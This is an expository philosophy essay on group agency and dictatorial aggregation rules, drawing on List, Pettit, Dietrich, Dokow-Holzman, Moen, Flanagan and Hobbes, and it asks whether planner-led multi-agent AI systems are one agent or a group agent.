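# Dictatorial group decisions, and whether a planner-led AI system is a group agent or one agent using tools

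## Group agents, dictators and planner-led AI systems

A group agent is a group that, as a whole, has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Companies are the usual example, and Philip Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds churches, political parties, trade unions, social clubs and states. People talk about such bodies much as they talk about persons, saying that a company wants to enter the Brazilian market or that a union thinks an offer is too low. Defenders of group agency hold that sentences like these can be literally true. On their view, a group can have an attitude (a belief, judgment, preference, goal or intention) that many of its members do not share.

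This idea is harder to defend when a single member settles every belief and goal of the group and everyone else carries out instructions. "The company wants" then seems to mean no more than "the owner wants", and the group looks like one person with a lot of help. Political philosophers know the problem from kings and sovereigns. Software engineers have now built AI systems with a similar structure, in which one language model plans a piece of work, hands parts of it to other model instances and writes up the results. Whether such a system is one agent using tools, a group with a mind of its own, or neither depends first on what an agent is.

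### What makes something an agent

In 2011, Christian List and Philip Pettit gave three conditions for agency, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) restates. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, which register how things are. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, which set its goals. And it has the capacity to process both and "to act on their basis". The account is functional, meaning that it concerns what these states do and leaves open what they consist of.

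Pettit's example of an agent is a small robot on a table top whose one goal is to keep bottles, cups and glasses upright. Its receptors scan the table, and when a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls over, grips the bottle and lifts it, adjusting each movement to the bottle's size, shape and position. Its receptor states represent the table, its construction disposes it towards upright bottles, and together these control its wheels and levers. Odd lighting may mislead it about where a bottle lies, and it may knock a bottle near the edge to the floor. Pettit still counts it as an agent because it gets things right reliably enough under normal conditions.

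Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns to face the sun, because it copes with changes in only one angle, while the robot pursues its goal across many different situations. He says this distinction rests on intuition about which variations are significant, so the boundary between agents and non-agents is not sharp. Something can qualify as an agent without language, consciousness or more than one goal, so one can ask whether an AI system is an agent without first settling whether it feels anything.

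### When a group meets the conditions

For a group to be an agent, the group as a whole has to do what the robot does. Pettit uses a rescue to show that acting together is not enough. Several people on a beach see a child in trouble in the water. None of them can save the child alone, so they follow the obvious plan and form a human chain. This is a joint action with a shared goal, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what a set of helpful individuals would come up with. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, which Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans". It also keeps using those procedures to update its attitudes as people join and leave.

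On Pettit's account, human groups also need members who intentionally, though not necessarily willingly, go along with what the group asks of them. A worker who signs up because the alternative is starvation still takes part. Pettit would hardly call someone a member who did not at least foresee that following instructions would contribute to what the group does. Ant colonies and beehives find food and nest sites and survive their enemies without any such understanding. Each insect is a simple agent, but it contributes more or less mechanically, like a cell in a body. Pettit first classes colonies with organisms and later in the same paper speaks of the group agents that insects form, so the label is loose. But the difference between how insects and human members contribute is clear enough.

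Theorists often represent how a group forms its attitudes as an aggregation function, a rule that takes the attitudes of all members and returns the attitudes of the group. Majority voting is a familiar example. When three trustees of a charity vote on whether to sell a building, the rule turns their three judgments into one. A dictatorship is an aggregation function under which the group's attitude on every question is that of one fixed member, whatever the others think.

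"Dictator" is a technical term here and doesn't imply force. If trustees gladly leave every decision to the founder, the founder is still a dictator. A trustee who has won every vote so far is not a dictator if the other two could have outvoted her. Dictatorship matters mainly because, according to a family of theorems, it is the only rule that meets certain other requirements.

Pettit briefly discusses a dictatorial group, drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In such a group, a single spokesperson declares the group's goals and beliefs, and the members follow what the spokesperson says. Pettit calls this a simple model of how a group agent might form, but concedes that one could also describe the result as an individual agent, the dictator, who has gained power because other people pursue his or her desires. He does not settle which description is right. He writes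 that few groups operate this way and moves on to groups that construct their attitudes together. Many AI systems do operate in something like this way, so the choice of description matters more for them than it did for his purposes.

### One run of a planner-led system

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Each running copy, or instance, has a context window, the text it can consider at one time, including its instructions, the files and web pages it has read, and its own earlier output. The window is finite and side tasks fill it quickly, so engineers often let one instance hand such tasks to others. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance of Claude, the company's language model, with its own context window, that does a task and returns only the result.

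Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a full run in which a user asks for a list of companies that build AI agents. The request goes to the planner (also called the orchestrator or lead agent), the instance that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The planner works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window, because the window cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments), which could include the plan. It then creates subagents and tells each one what to look for, what form its report should take and where its part of the task ends. One subagent might cover medical software and another banking.

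Each subagent searches the web in its own context window, judges what it has found and searches again. It then returns its findings to the planner, which decides whether they are enough. If not, the planner can change its approach or create more subagents. Once it has enough, it writes the report, and another instance adds citations before the user receives it.

In this run, the plan is saved in an external store and the findings go directly to the planner. Other systems make more use of shared memory, which is a store outside any one instance that several instances read or write, such as a file, a plan or a message board. The "agent teams" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, share a task list, and Anthropic notes that teammates also message each other directly. A planner can also have its subagents save their results in a shared record and write its answer from that.

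Subagents in planner-led systems tend to have a narrow view. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, describe them as "non-proactive", meaning that they run only when the central controller assigns them a subtask. But the planner does not always have sole control. In He and colleagues' prototype, one planner directs four other agents, for code, mathematics, search and common sense, and the user sees the plan as a diagram of linked steps. The user can delete a step or give it to a different agent, and the software applies the change without input from the planner.

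### A planner and a script

A very different system can look the same from outside. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* separates cases in which Claude coordinates the workers from cases in which "a script holds the plan instead of Claude's turn-by-turn judgment". Anthropic calls the second arrangement a dynamic workflow. Claude writes a program for the task, and other software runs it and starts subagents as the program directs. If the job is to convert 500 files to a new format, the program might start one subagent to convert each file and then another to check the result.

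A program of this sort is a scripted orchestrator: ordinary code that passes tasks and messages between model instances. On the functional view, the planner in the research run has attitudes. It registers what the subagents report, has the user's request as its goal, and revises its plan when the reports are unsatisfactory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, caution that saying a model "plans" means only that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a human being. The functional view is compatible with this caution, because attributing attitudes in this sense implies little about what goes on inside the planner. A scripted orchestrator has no such attitudes. It follows steps in an order its author fixed beforehand, and Reid and colleagues accordingly distinguish predefined pipelines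 of this kind from agents.

Running on code does not rule out agency, since Pettit's robot also runs on code. But unlike the robot, the script only routes messages and does not adjust its course to a goal when the situation changes, which makes it more like the sunflower. A programmer could add sensors and branches until the script resembled the robot, and there is probably no exact point at which it would become an agent. A script that only passes work along, though, is clearly not an agent. A dictator is a member whose attitudes become the group's. Such a script has no attitudes, so it cannot be a dictator, even if every message in the system passes through it. If the system has attitudes at all, they must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the subagents, from whoever wrote the script, or from the arrangement as a whole.

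### Four verdicts

On the first possible view, a planner-led system is one agent using tools. The planner is the agent, and it uses subagents as it uses a search engine. A tool in this sense contributes no goals of its own to the result, though it may well be an agent in other respects. A courier, for example, has goals, but they don't affect what is in the parcel.

On a second view, the system is a group agent with attitudes of its own, and the planner and subagents are its members. Pettit's requirement that human members be able to foresee that they are contributing to a larger project counts against this view. Reid and colleagues observe that the delegates of a central orchestrator generally cannot see the full task, and a subagent that doesn't know there is a larger project can hardly foresee contributing to it. Instructions that explain the project would weaken this objection, and it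 is debatable whether a condition Pettit wrote for humans applies to software.

Alternatively, the system may be one agent made up of many model instances, as an animal is made up of cells or a colony of ants. On this view, the agent is the whole system, and the planner is only a part of it, even if it does more than the other parts. This is somewhat plausible when every instance runs the same model, since two context windows need not mean two agents.

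The remaining possibility is that the system contains several agents but is not a group agent. Its members cooperate, perhaps very well, but like the people on the beach, they have no common procedure for deciding what to do in a different situation.

A system's layout does not settle which of these verdicts is right. Reid and colleagues distinguish four layouts: a single agent with tools, a central orchestrator with delegates, a swarm that shares a goal without central control, and a network of agents that each have their own task. This classification helps predict how systems fail, but a central orchestrator is compatible with at least the first three verdicts, and a swarm could be a group agent or a crowd.

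### Four questions

Four questions do more to separate the verdicts, and they apply to committees and states as well as to software.

- Reduction: are the system's attitudes those of one member on every question?
- Influence: do the other members' inputs change the system's attitudes?
- Replacement: do the system's attitudes survive a change of the deciding member?
- Explanatory gain: does treating the whole as an agent explain more than treating the deciding member as one?

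Reduction and influence are different questions, although they are nearly the same under a dictatorship in the strict sense, because the rule ignores everyone but the dictator. A member's influence is the probability that changing that member's input, with the others held fixed, changes the group's attitude. Under a strict dictatorship, that probability is zero for everyone except the dictator. A planner, however, reads the subagents' reports before it reaches a conclusion. If a subagent finds that one of the companies has gone bankrupt, the planner drops the company from the list, but the list still expresses the planner's conclusion. Here the system's attitudes are the planner's, even though the subagents have influence. That influence alone does not make them members of a group agent, just as a thermometer does not form a group with its owner by changing what the owner believes about the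 weather.

Pettit's point about personnel also applies to replacing the planner. A company that changes its chief executive usually keeps its contracts and most of its plans. If engineers replace the planner mid-run and the new one reads the saved plan and carries on, that is some reason to think the goals don't belong to the old planner alone. It is weak evidence when both planners are instances of one model, because the second might have arrived at the same plan without reading the saved one.

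Explanatory gain is easy to confuse with a gain in performance. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure of the latter, which they call collaboration gain:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

Here $\Phi_M$ is the performance of the multi-agent system and $\Phi_S$ is the best performance of a single agent with the same total resources. If a team solved 60 problems and a single agent with an equal budget solved 50, $\Gamma$ would be 1.2, and Fan and colleagues would credit the excess over 1 to collaboration. This helps in deciding whether to build a team, but a planner with good tools may also score above 1, and a quarrelsome committee that does worse than its best member may still be a group agent. Explanatory gain concerns prediction and understanding. It exists if someone who knew everything about the deciding member's beliefs and goals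 would still miss something about what the system does that they could see by treating the whole as an agent.

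## A committee in which one member decides everything

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a valid contract with the plaintiff and did what that contract forbids. The judges agree on the law but not on the facts.

| | Contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
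| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

"Breach" means only that he did the thing in question, so Judge 3 can accept it and still deny that there was a contract.

Each judge is consistent, but the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that he is not liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this problem the discursive dilemma. It generalises the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars had found in courts with several judges, and Pettit argues that any group that professes purposes will run into it. It need not happen often. If each of the three judges decided contract and breach by separate coin tosses, 6 of the 64 equally likely outcomes would produce the contradiction. This doesn't estimate the rate in real courts, but a group that makes many connected decisions can expect to meet the problem eventually.

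Now suppose that Judge 1 decides everything.

| | Contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (dictator) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group's row is a copy of Judge 1's. The other two judges could write anything in theirs, and the group would still be consistent as long as Judge 1 is. The group needs no second vote or procedure for repairing contradictions.

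### Which rules are always consistent

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns four conditions on an aggregation function:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each member is consistent and takes a position on every question.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also consistent and complete.
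- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

Dietrich and List (2005) recall in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* that no rule meets all four conditions for propositions connected like those before the judges. With three members, the first table is enough to prove this. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters, and that the same number has the same effect on every proposition, including negations such as "not liable". If two votes out of three are enough, the group accepts "contract", "breach" and "not liable", which have two votes each. If two votes are not enough, one vote must beat two, because the group has to take a position on every question.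 The group then accepts "no contract", "no breach" and "liable". These are the only two ways to count the votes, and each leads the group to contradict itself.

Anonymity already rules out dictators, so this theorem does not single them out. Dietrich and List replace anonymity with unanimity, the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. They also weaken systematicity to independence, which still makes the group's judgment on each proposition depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, but allows a different rule for each proposition. They prove that if the agenda (the set of propositions on which the group must take a position) is sufficiently connected, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity. Dokow and Holzman independently reached the same result in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010).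 The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting follows from it, at least for rankings without ties, because a ranking can be written as a list of yes-or-no judgments such as "x is better than y".

Dietrich and List show that if one keeps systematicity but drops unanimity, the rule must be either a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, under which the group adopts the opposite of everything one member thinks. Inverse dictatorship fails for the judges, because reversing Judge 2's opinions gives the inconsistent judgments "no contract", "breach" and "liable". It works for rankings, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking. A member can therefore have complete influence over a group's attitudes while sharing none of them.

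### Why the agenda matters

The three judges can satisfy independence and unanimity without a dictator if the court accepts only what all three accept and rejects everything else. In the first table, the court then rejects "contract", "breach" and "liable", which is consistent. Its verdicts on these three questions will always be consistent, because all three judges accept "liable" exactly when all three accept both "contract" and "breach". List and Pettit's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rule violates systematicity: "contract" needs three votes, while "no contract" needs only one. Dokow and Holzman show that every rule meeting their conditions on this agenda accepts exactly what all members of some fixed group of judges accept. That group may include all three judges or as few as one, who is then a dictator.

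Suppose the court must also rule on whether at least one of the two findings holds, perhaps because costs depend on it. The agenda is now {p, q, p and q, p or q}, with p for "contract" and q for "breach". All three judges in the first table accept "contract or breach", because Judge 1 accepts both findings, Judge 2 accepts "contract" and Judge 3 accepts "breach". Under the same rule, the court would accept "contract or breach" but reject each of them separately. Dokow and Holzman find that on this agenda, the only consistent rules that satisfy independence and unanimity are dictatorships.

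The extra proposition matters because it allows new deductions. On the smaller agenda, rejecting one proposition never forces anyone to accept another, whatever their other positions are. On the larger one, a judge who accepts "contract or breach" and rejects "contract" has to accept "breach". Chains of such deductions now lead from any position on any question to any other position, a condition that Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe named total blockedness.

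Dokow and Holzman's proof shows how this produces a dictator. A set of members is decisive on a position if the position prevails whenever they, and only they, hold it. The chains of deduction carry decisiveness from each position to the next, so the same sets are decisive on every question. Suppose a decisive set is split in two, with one half holding Judge 2's opinions, the other half Judge 3's, and everyone outside the set Judge 1's. If neither half were decisive alone, the group would accept "contract" and "breach", since only one half opposes each, but reject "liable", which the whole decisive set opposes. This would repeat the inconsistency of the discursive dilemma, so one of the halves must be decisive. The whole committee is decisive by unanimity, so repeatedly splitting it and keeping the decisive half leaves a single member, who is the dictator.

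The remaining step is to show that this member also prevails when others take the same side. This step fails on some agendas, such as {p, q, p if and only if q}, in which every connection between propositions depends on whether a number is odd or even. On that agenda, three judges can consistently accept whatever an odd number of them accept, so one vote wins, two lose and three win. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive", and it is hard to imagine a court adopting it. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025), an extension of this work, drops the unanimity condition and identifies the symmetric sets of yes-or-no positions for which dictatorships are still the only rules.

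Real committees do not have to choose between contradiction and dictatorship. Dietrich and List think independence is debatable and value the theorems mainly for showing which conditions a group has to relax. Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) goes through the options that List and Pettit consider. A group could require a large enough supermajority to accept a proposition or its negation, but it would then often have no view. It could give some members more weight, but List and Pettit reject this because it is undemocratic and the group would lose information spread among its members. They prefer to give up systematicity, for example through a premise-based procedure, in which the judges vote on "contract" and "breach" and the court deduces the rest. In the first table, the court then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not.

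### Reading the group's judgment from its members

List and Pettit draw a lesson from such cases about how a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes. Supervenience here means that, under a given procedure, the group's attitudes can't differ unless the members' attitudes do. Proposition-wise supervenience means that the members' judgments on a proposition settle the group's judgment on it. Set-wise supervenience means only that the members' whole sets of judgments settle the group's whole set. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2010), List and Pettit argue that a rational group needs the set-wise kind.

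In a second court, Judge 1 again accepts everything, but Judges 2 and 3 both think that there was a breach and no contract. The votes on liability are the same as in the first court: one yes and two noes. Under the premise-based procedure, however, the first court finds the defendant liable and the second does not, because a majority of the second court thinks there was no contract. The judges' votes on liability therefore don't determine either court's ruling, but all their judgments together do, so there is nothing mysterious about the group's decision.

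A dictator's judgment on liability, and on every other question, is the group's judgment. The dictator's row of the table is therefore enough to determine all the group's attitudes, which is why dictatorship looks like the clearest case of a group that is nothing over and above one of its members.

A rational group may not need even set-wise supervenience. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), which concerns the rationality of beliefs, argues that a systematic feedback relation between a group's rationality and some of its members' behaviour is probably enough. A clerk might, for instance, return contradictory rulings until the judges learn to avoid them. That would explain how the court stays consistent without giving a formula that derives its rulings from the judges' opinions. This matters less for a dictatorship, where the formula is as simple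 as it could be.

### Dictators, pivotal voters and influence

When three judges decide by majority vote and two of them disagree, the third settles the result. She is the pivotal voter on that occasion, but she isn't a dictator, because her colleagues could have outvoted her by both voting against her. A "random dictator", whom the rule picks at random for each decision, isn't a dictator either, because no single member prevails every time.

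Agreement with the outcome is weaker still. In the first table, the premise-based procedure gives exactly Judge 1's opinions, but if Judge 2 had also rejected "contract", the court's opinions would have differed from Judge 1's. A fourth colleague without a vote might read each ruling and sincerely adopt it as her own view. She would then always agree with the court while having no influence on its rulings.

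To calculate influence, let $x$ be the list of votes on one question, $x^{(i)}$ the same list with member $i$'s vote reversed, and $f$ the rule. Member $i$'s influence is then

$$I_i(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})\right].$$

Suppose each of the three judges votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. If Judge 1 is the dictator, reversing his vote always reverses the ruling, and reversing anyone else's never does, so the judges' influences are 1, 0 and 0. Under majority rule, a judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each judge's influence is 1/2. If a yes ruling requires three yes votes, a judge's vote matters only when the other two both vote yes, so each judge's influence is 1/4.

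These numbers are probabilities, not shares of power, so they need not add up to 1. They also depend on how people vote. If two judges agree nine times out of ten, the third judge's influence under majority rule is only 1/10. Under dictatorship, the influences stay at 1, 0 and 0 however the judges vote.

### One specialist for each question

A group can be just as unequal on every factual question without having a dictator. Suppose Judge 1, an expert on contracts, decides alone whether there was a contract, while Judge 2 examines the evidence and decides alone whether there was a breach. The court deduces liability from their two findings. This is a distributed premise-based procedure. Judge 1 has influence 1 on "contract", Judge 2 has influence 1 on "breach", and Judge 3 has no influence on anything.

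Neither specialist alone determines the conclusion. If Judge 2 finds no breach, the defendant is not liable whatever Judge 1 thinks, so Judge 1's finding matters only when Judge 2 finds a breach. This happens half the time if each judge is equally likely to find either way, independently of the other. Each specialist therefore has influence 1/2 on "contract and breach", the same as a judge has on a single question under majority rule.

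The court may reach a conclusion that no judge believes. Suppose Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and Judge 2 thinks there was a breach but no contract. Both would find the defendant not liable. If Judge 3 would too, the court finds him liable even though every judge disagrees. The procedure avoids the dictatorship theorem because it violates both independence and unanimity.

This does not yet make the court a group agent, since a bookkeeper could combine the two findings without the court having any goal or any way of dealing with new situations. The ruling can be fully explained by two people and a rule of inference. But it can no longer be explained by one person alone, and the reduction question is only whether it can.

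### The dictator who consults

List and Pettit worry that unequal weights waste information, but this assumes that members with less weight contribute in no other way. Real dictators usually consult others before deciding. Suppose a presiding judge decides everything but first asks three colleagues whether there was a contract. She has no evidence of her own and starts out thinking that a contract is as likely as not. The colleagues investigate independently, and each reports the truth 80% of the time.

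By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies her odds that there was a contract by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. If $k$ of the three say yes, her odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{contract} \mid k)}{P(\text{no contract} \mid k)} = 4^{k} \times 4^{-(3-k)} = 4^{2k-3}.$$

Two yeses and a no give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. One yes and two noes give 20%. She therefore accepts "contract" exactly when most of the reports are yeses. She will be right with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, whereas without the reports she could only have guessed.

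The system's aggregation function depends on what one counts as the members' inputs. If the inputs are everyone's final judgments, the system is a dictatorship, because a colleague who still disagrees after hearing the other reports can't change the ruling. If the inputs are the three reports, the system uses majority rule. Each colleague then has influence 1/2 if one assumes, as before, that the reports are independent and equally likely to go either way. The reports in this example track the same fact, so each colleague's influence is instead 0.32, the probability that two colleagues who are each 80% reliable contradict one another.

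When there are several questions, the presiding judge resembles an inclusive committee even more closely, because her rulings can match a premise-based vote among her colleagues although she alone decides. Suppose the colleagues report on "contract" and "breach" separately, and she regards the two as independent and initially considers each as likely to be true as false. If two out of three say yes on each question, she gives each a probability of 0.8 and both together a probability of 0.64, so she finds the defendant liable. If the majority says no on either question, the probability of liability is below 0.2, so she finds the defendant not liable.

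This depends on how reliable the colleagues are. If each were right only 60% of the time, two yeses out of three would give "contract" and "breach" a probability of 0.6 each, and both together only 0.36. A judge who accepted whatever was more likely than not would then accept "contract" and "breach" but reject "liable", reproducing the discursive dilemma in her own judgments. The theorems assume that individual members are consistent, so a dictator makes the group consistent only if she has first made her own judgments consistent.

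The colleagues influence the judge, but the reduction claim still holds for final attitudes, as it did for the planner that read its subagents' reports. Without the colleagues, the judge would have different attitudes, or none, and so would the group. Someone who knew everything about her except the contents of the reports could not predict her rulings.

It doesn't follow that the four of them form a group agent. The presiding judge follows the majority of reports because of what she believes about her colleagues, and she can stop doing so when those beliefs change. Suppose she learns that one colleague is right 95% of the time and the other two only 60%. That colleague's report shifts her odds by a factor of 19, and the other two together shift them by at most 2.25. She will now rule as the most reliable colleague reports every time, even though the court's rules haven't changed. This suggests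 that the judge is the agent and her colleagues are her sources of information. The case would be different if the law bound her to follow the majority of reports even when she had good reason to distrust them, because the majority would then decide regardless of her own judgment.

### When voters capture an inclusive procedure

Moen thinks the premise-based procedure only seems to do the opposite of dictatorship, which would reduce a group to one member. In his example, a committee must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. The three members' opinions follow the same pattern as the three judges'. Two oppose tenure, one because of the teaching and the other because of the research.

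If the members vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, the academic gets tenure. But if the two opponents care mainly about the final decision, each can vote against the quality she thinks the candidate has. The committee then rejects tenure, as it would under a conclusion-based procedure, in which members vote directly on the decision. If the members care mainly about the reasons, both procedures lead to tenure, because under the conclusion-based one the two opponents vote for tenure to protect the committee's findings on research and teaching. Moen gets the same pattern for a third procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes. He concludes that the members' preferences determine the outcome, and that the procedure meant to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference.

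Strategic voting can also make a group hold beliefs that none of its members hold. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policies and vote against this premise so that the party will reach the conclusion they want. The party then denies something that all its members believe, even though the evidence for it is easy to find. Treating the party as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence would not have helped predict this.

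List and Pettit have considered how to encourage honest voting. One idea is to choose the procedure that fits what members care about, but Moen answers that the members' preferences would still determine the result. Another is to build a culture in which people approve of honesty and disapprove of strategic votes. Moen accepts that this would restore the group's control over its own attitudes if it worked. He doubts that it will, because members would have to know one another's sincere opinions and disapprove when someone misrepresents them. In his examples, most members misrepresent their own opinions.

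I think the better reply would be to grant much of this and question what it proves about reduction. When the two opponents of tenure vote strategically, the committee concludes that the candidate is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher. No member believes both. The members may together control the committee's attitudes, but those attitudes still aren't any one member's, and the procedure still explains why each opponent had to misstate a different opinion. Moen makes a good case for looking at the individuals to understand such a committee, but he hasn't shown that a captured committee is the same as one with a dictator.

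Moen reports that Dietrich and List proved elsewhere that, under some further conditions, dictatorship is the only consistent rule that no member can ever manipulate by voting dishonestly. Moen adds that this advantage doesn't help defenders of group agency, because a group ruled by a dictator has no attitudes beyond the dictator's. The rule also protects only against dishonest votes on the final judgments. A colleague who wants the defendant to go free can still send the consulting judge a false report, which will change the ruling if the other two reports disagree.

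### Whether the theorems show what List and Pettit claim

Flanagan (2018), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support List and Pettit's conclusion. As he reconstructs it, their argument starts from the finding that dictatorship is the only rule that always turns members' attitudes into rational group attitudes. Yet people successfully attribute intentions to groups all the time, so some of these intentions are either not fully rational or not determined by applying a rule to the members' attitudes. List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational, and infer that some are not determined in this way.

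The inference needs another premise, which Flanagan says they leave unstated: that people can identify a group's intention even when no rule determines it. He thinks this is false. We can learn what a person intends without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can tell us. But a group can't speak for itself, and a spokesperson can find out what it intends only from the members' attitudes together with a rule for combining them. If every group intention that anyone can identify follows from a rule, the theorems support the opposite conclusion, that some group intentions are not fully rational.

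Flanagan supports this with the way people talk about courts. They report what a court decided by counting the judges' votes on the outcome, even when the published opinions contain majorities for contradictory reasons. In a 1949 United States Supreme Court case, a dissenting judge complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", yet people still call the result the court's decision. Flanagan therefore suggests holding groups to a less demanding standard of rationality, which rules out circular preferences but allows an intention to conflict with the group's beliefs.

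A defender of List and Pettit could point to rules that produce consistent judgments, such as the premise-based procedure. Flanagan replies that a rule fixed in advance makes a group's attitudes consistent without the group reflecting on them, and that this isn't full rationality. He would say the same of a rule that lets a chairman decide whenever the votes conflict. He grants that a group could qualify by holding a further vote on which of its contradictory judgments to give up, but notes that courts don't do this.

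It seems more promising to dispute Flanagan's claim about how we identify a group's attitudes. Pettit's robot doesn't testify either, yet we can tell what it is trying to do by watching it set bottles upright. If a company keeps raising its offer for a rival and borrows money to pay for it, observers can reasonably conclude that it intends to buy the rival, without knowing how its directors voted. Flanagan says groups cannot behave on their own part, but on a functional account of agency that is the point in dispute. Even if he is right about rules, the two-specialist court is not reducible to either specialist. It is reducible in his sense, which is that the members' attitudes determine the group's by a rule.

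A dictator's group has attitudes that follow from a rule and are as rational as the dictator's own, so the conflict between following a rule and being rational disappears. The group also has the first-person testimony that Flanagan thinks groups lack, but only because the dictator states the group's intentions when she states her own.

### The four questions for the committee

When a strict dictator decides everything for a committee, the committee's judgments reduce to the dictator's, and the other members have no influence. If the dictator consults them, they can have influence, but the committee's judgments still reduce to the dictator's, provided that reduction concerns final judgments. If two specialists each decide some of the questions, the committee's judgments, taken together, are not those of any one member.

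When the dictator changes, the committee's attitudes change too, unless the new dictator happens to agree with the old one. If Judge 1 retires and Judge 2 takes over, the court in the first table goes from holding the defendant liable to finding him not liable, although all three people have the same opinions as before. A consulting judge's rulings may well stay the same under a successor, because a successor who reads the same reports and trusts her colleagues as much will reach the same conclusions. But that only shows that two people drew the same inference from the same evidence. A successor who kept to an earlier ruling that she would not have made herself would be better evidence that the view belonged to the committee, but the rule of dictatorship does not require her to do so.

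In a strict dictatorship, treating the whole committee as an agent explains nothing that one couldn't learn from the dictator. With a consulting dictator, it helps to know about the colleagues and their reports, but this doesn't require supposing that the committee has beliefs of its own. The two-specialist court is a better case for explanatory gain. Someone who expects the court to reason from its findings to their consequences will correctly predict that it holds the defendant liable, while someone who asks any of its judges what they think about liability will predict the opposite. A critic like Moen can still make the right prediction from the two specialists' findings and the procedure, so the gain is largest for an observer who knows the court's findings but not who made them.

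## A sovereign, a state and a firm run by one person

A king who decides everything for his country is like a judge who decides everything for a court. But unlike a court, a country borrows money, signs treaties and fights wars, and most of the people who carry out its decisions never meet the king. Philosophers formed their views about groups with a single ruler by considering cases like this, and they usually start from the account in chapter 16 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651).

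### One person speaking for many

Hobbes argues that a multitude of people becomes one person when a single representative speaks and acts for all of them. The unity comes from the representative, and the people themselves can remain as divided as before.

Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. In the first case he is a natural person, and in the second an artificial one. The word comes from *persona*, which Hobbes traces to the disguises and masks of the theatre. His first example of an artificial person is the stage player, so *Hobbes on the Simulation of Collective Agency* (Martell 2009) begins with that example.

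A stage player can make a promise in character without anyone having to keep it. Outside the theatre, someone has often agreed to answer for what a representative does. Hobbes calls the one who agreed the author and the representative the actor. A woman who sends a proxy to sign a lease is the author of the signature, and she owes the rent as if she had signed it herself. Martell argues that she can't simply have transferred a right to the proxy, because that would give her an obligation to the proxy, but she owes the rent to the landlord. On his reconstruction, she declares in advance that when the proxy signs in her name, she gives up whatever rights she would have given up by signing.

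A sovereign is an actor for a whole group, and each member has declared himself the author of what the sovereign does in the group's name. Such a group is a commonwealth. A trade association can also have an actor, but it depends on a commonwealth to exist. A crowd has no actor, and its members at most happen to do similar things at the same time.

The author need not be the one the actor represents. Hobbes says that an overseer can represent a bridge. The bridge can't authorize anyone, but its owner can, and if the overseer orders new planks in the bridge's name, the owner must make sure the supplier is paid. Even a pagan god can own property in this way. Martell imagines the ruler of Athens appointing an officer to represent the goddess Athena. The officer buys a ship in her name, charges passengers a fare and pays the seller. Athena then appears to invest money and settle her debts, although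 she doesn't exist.

### Whether the commonwealth acts

Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes thinks groups really act. Several believe he does, while David Runciman holds that in Hobbes's theory a sovereign assembly can act but a commonwealth can't. Martell thinks that, in Hobbes's view, no group acts and authorized representation only simulates a collective agent.

The dispute is over whether a sentence like "Congress passed a housing bill", which seems to attribute an action to Congress as a whole, can be literally true. "The audience leaves the theatre" means that each member leaves. "The soldiers surround the building" describes several people acting together, since no soldier can surround a building alone. The sentence about Congress fits neither pattern, because some members opposed the bill.

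Martell's first argument is that representing something as acting doesn't imply that it acts. When a film actor's line represents a character making a threat, it doesn't follow that the character exists or that anyone has made a threat. Similarly, a king can represent his commonwealth as declaring war without the commonwealth declaring war. The second argument comes from Hobbes's physics. For Hobbes, a voluntary action proceeds from the will, which is the last appetite or aversion before the action. Appetites and aversions are motions in a body that has sense organs, a brain and a heart. People and many animals have such bodies, but groups don't.

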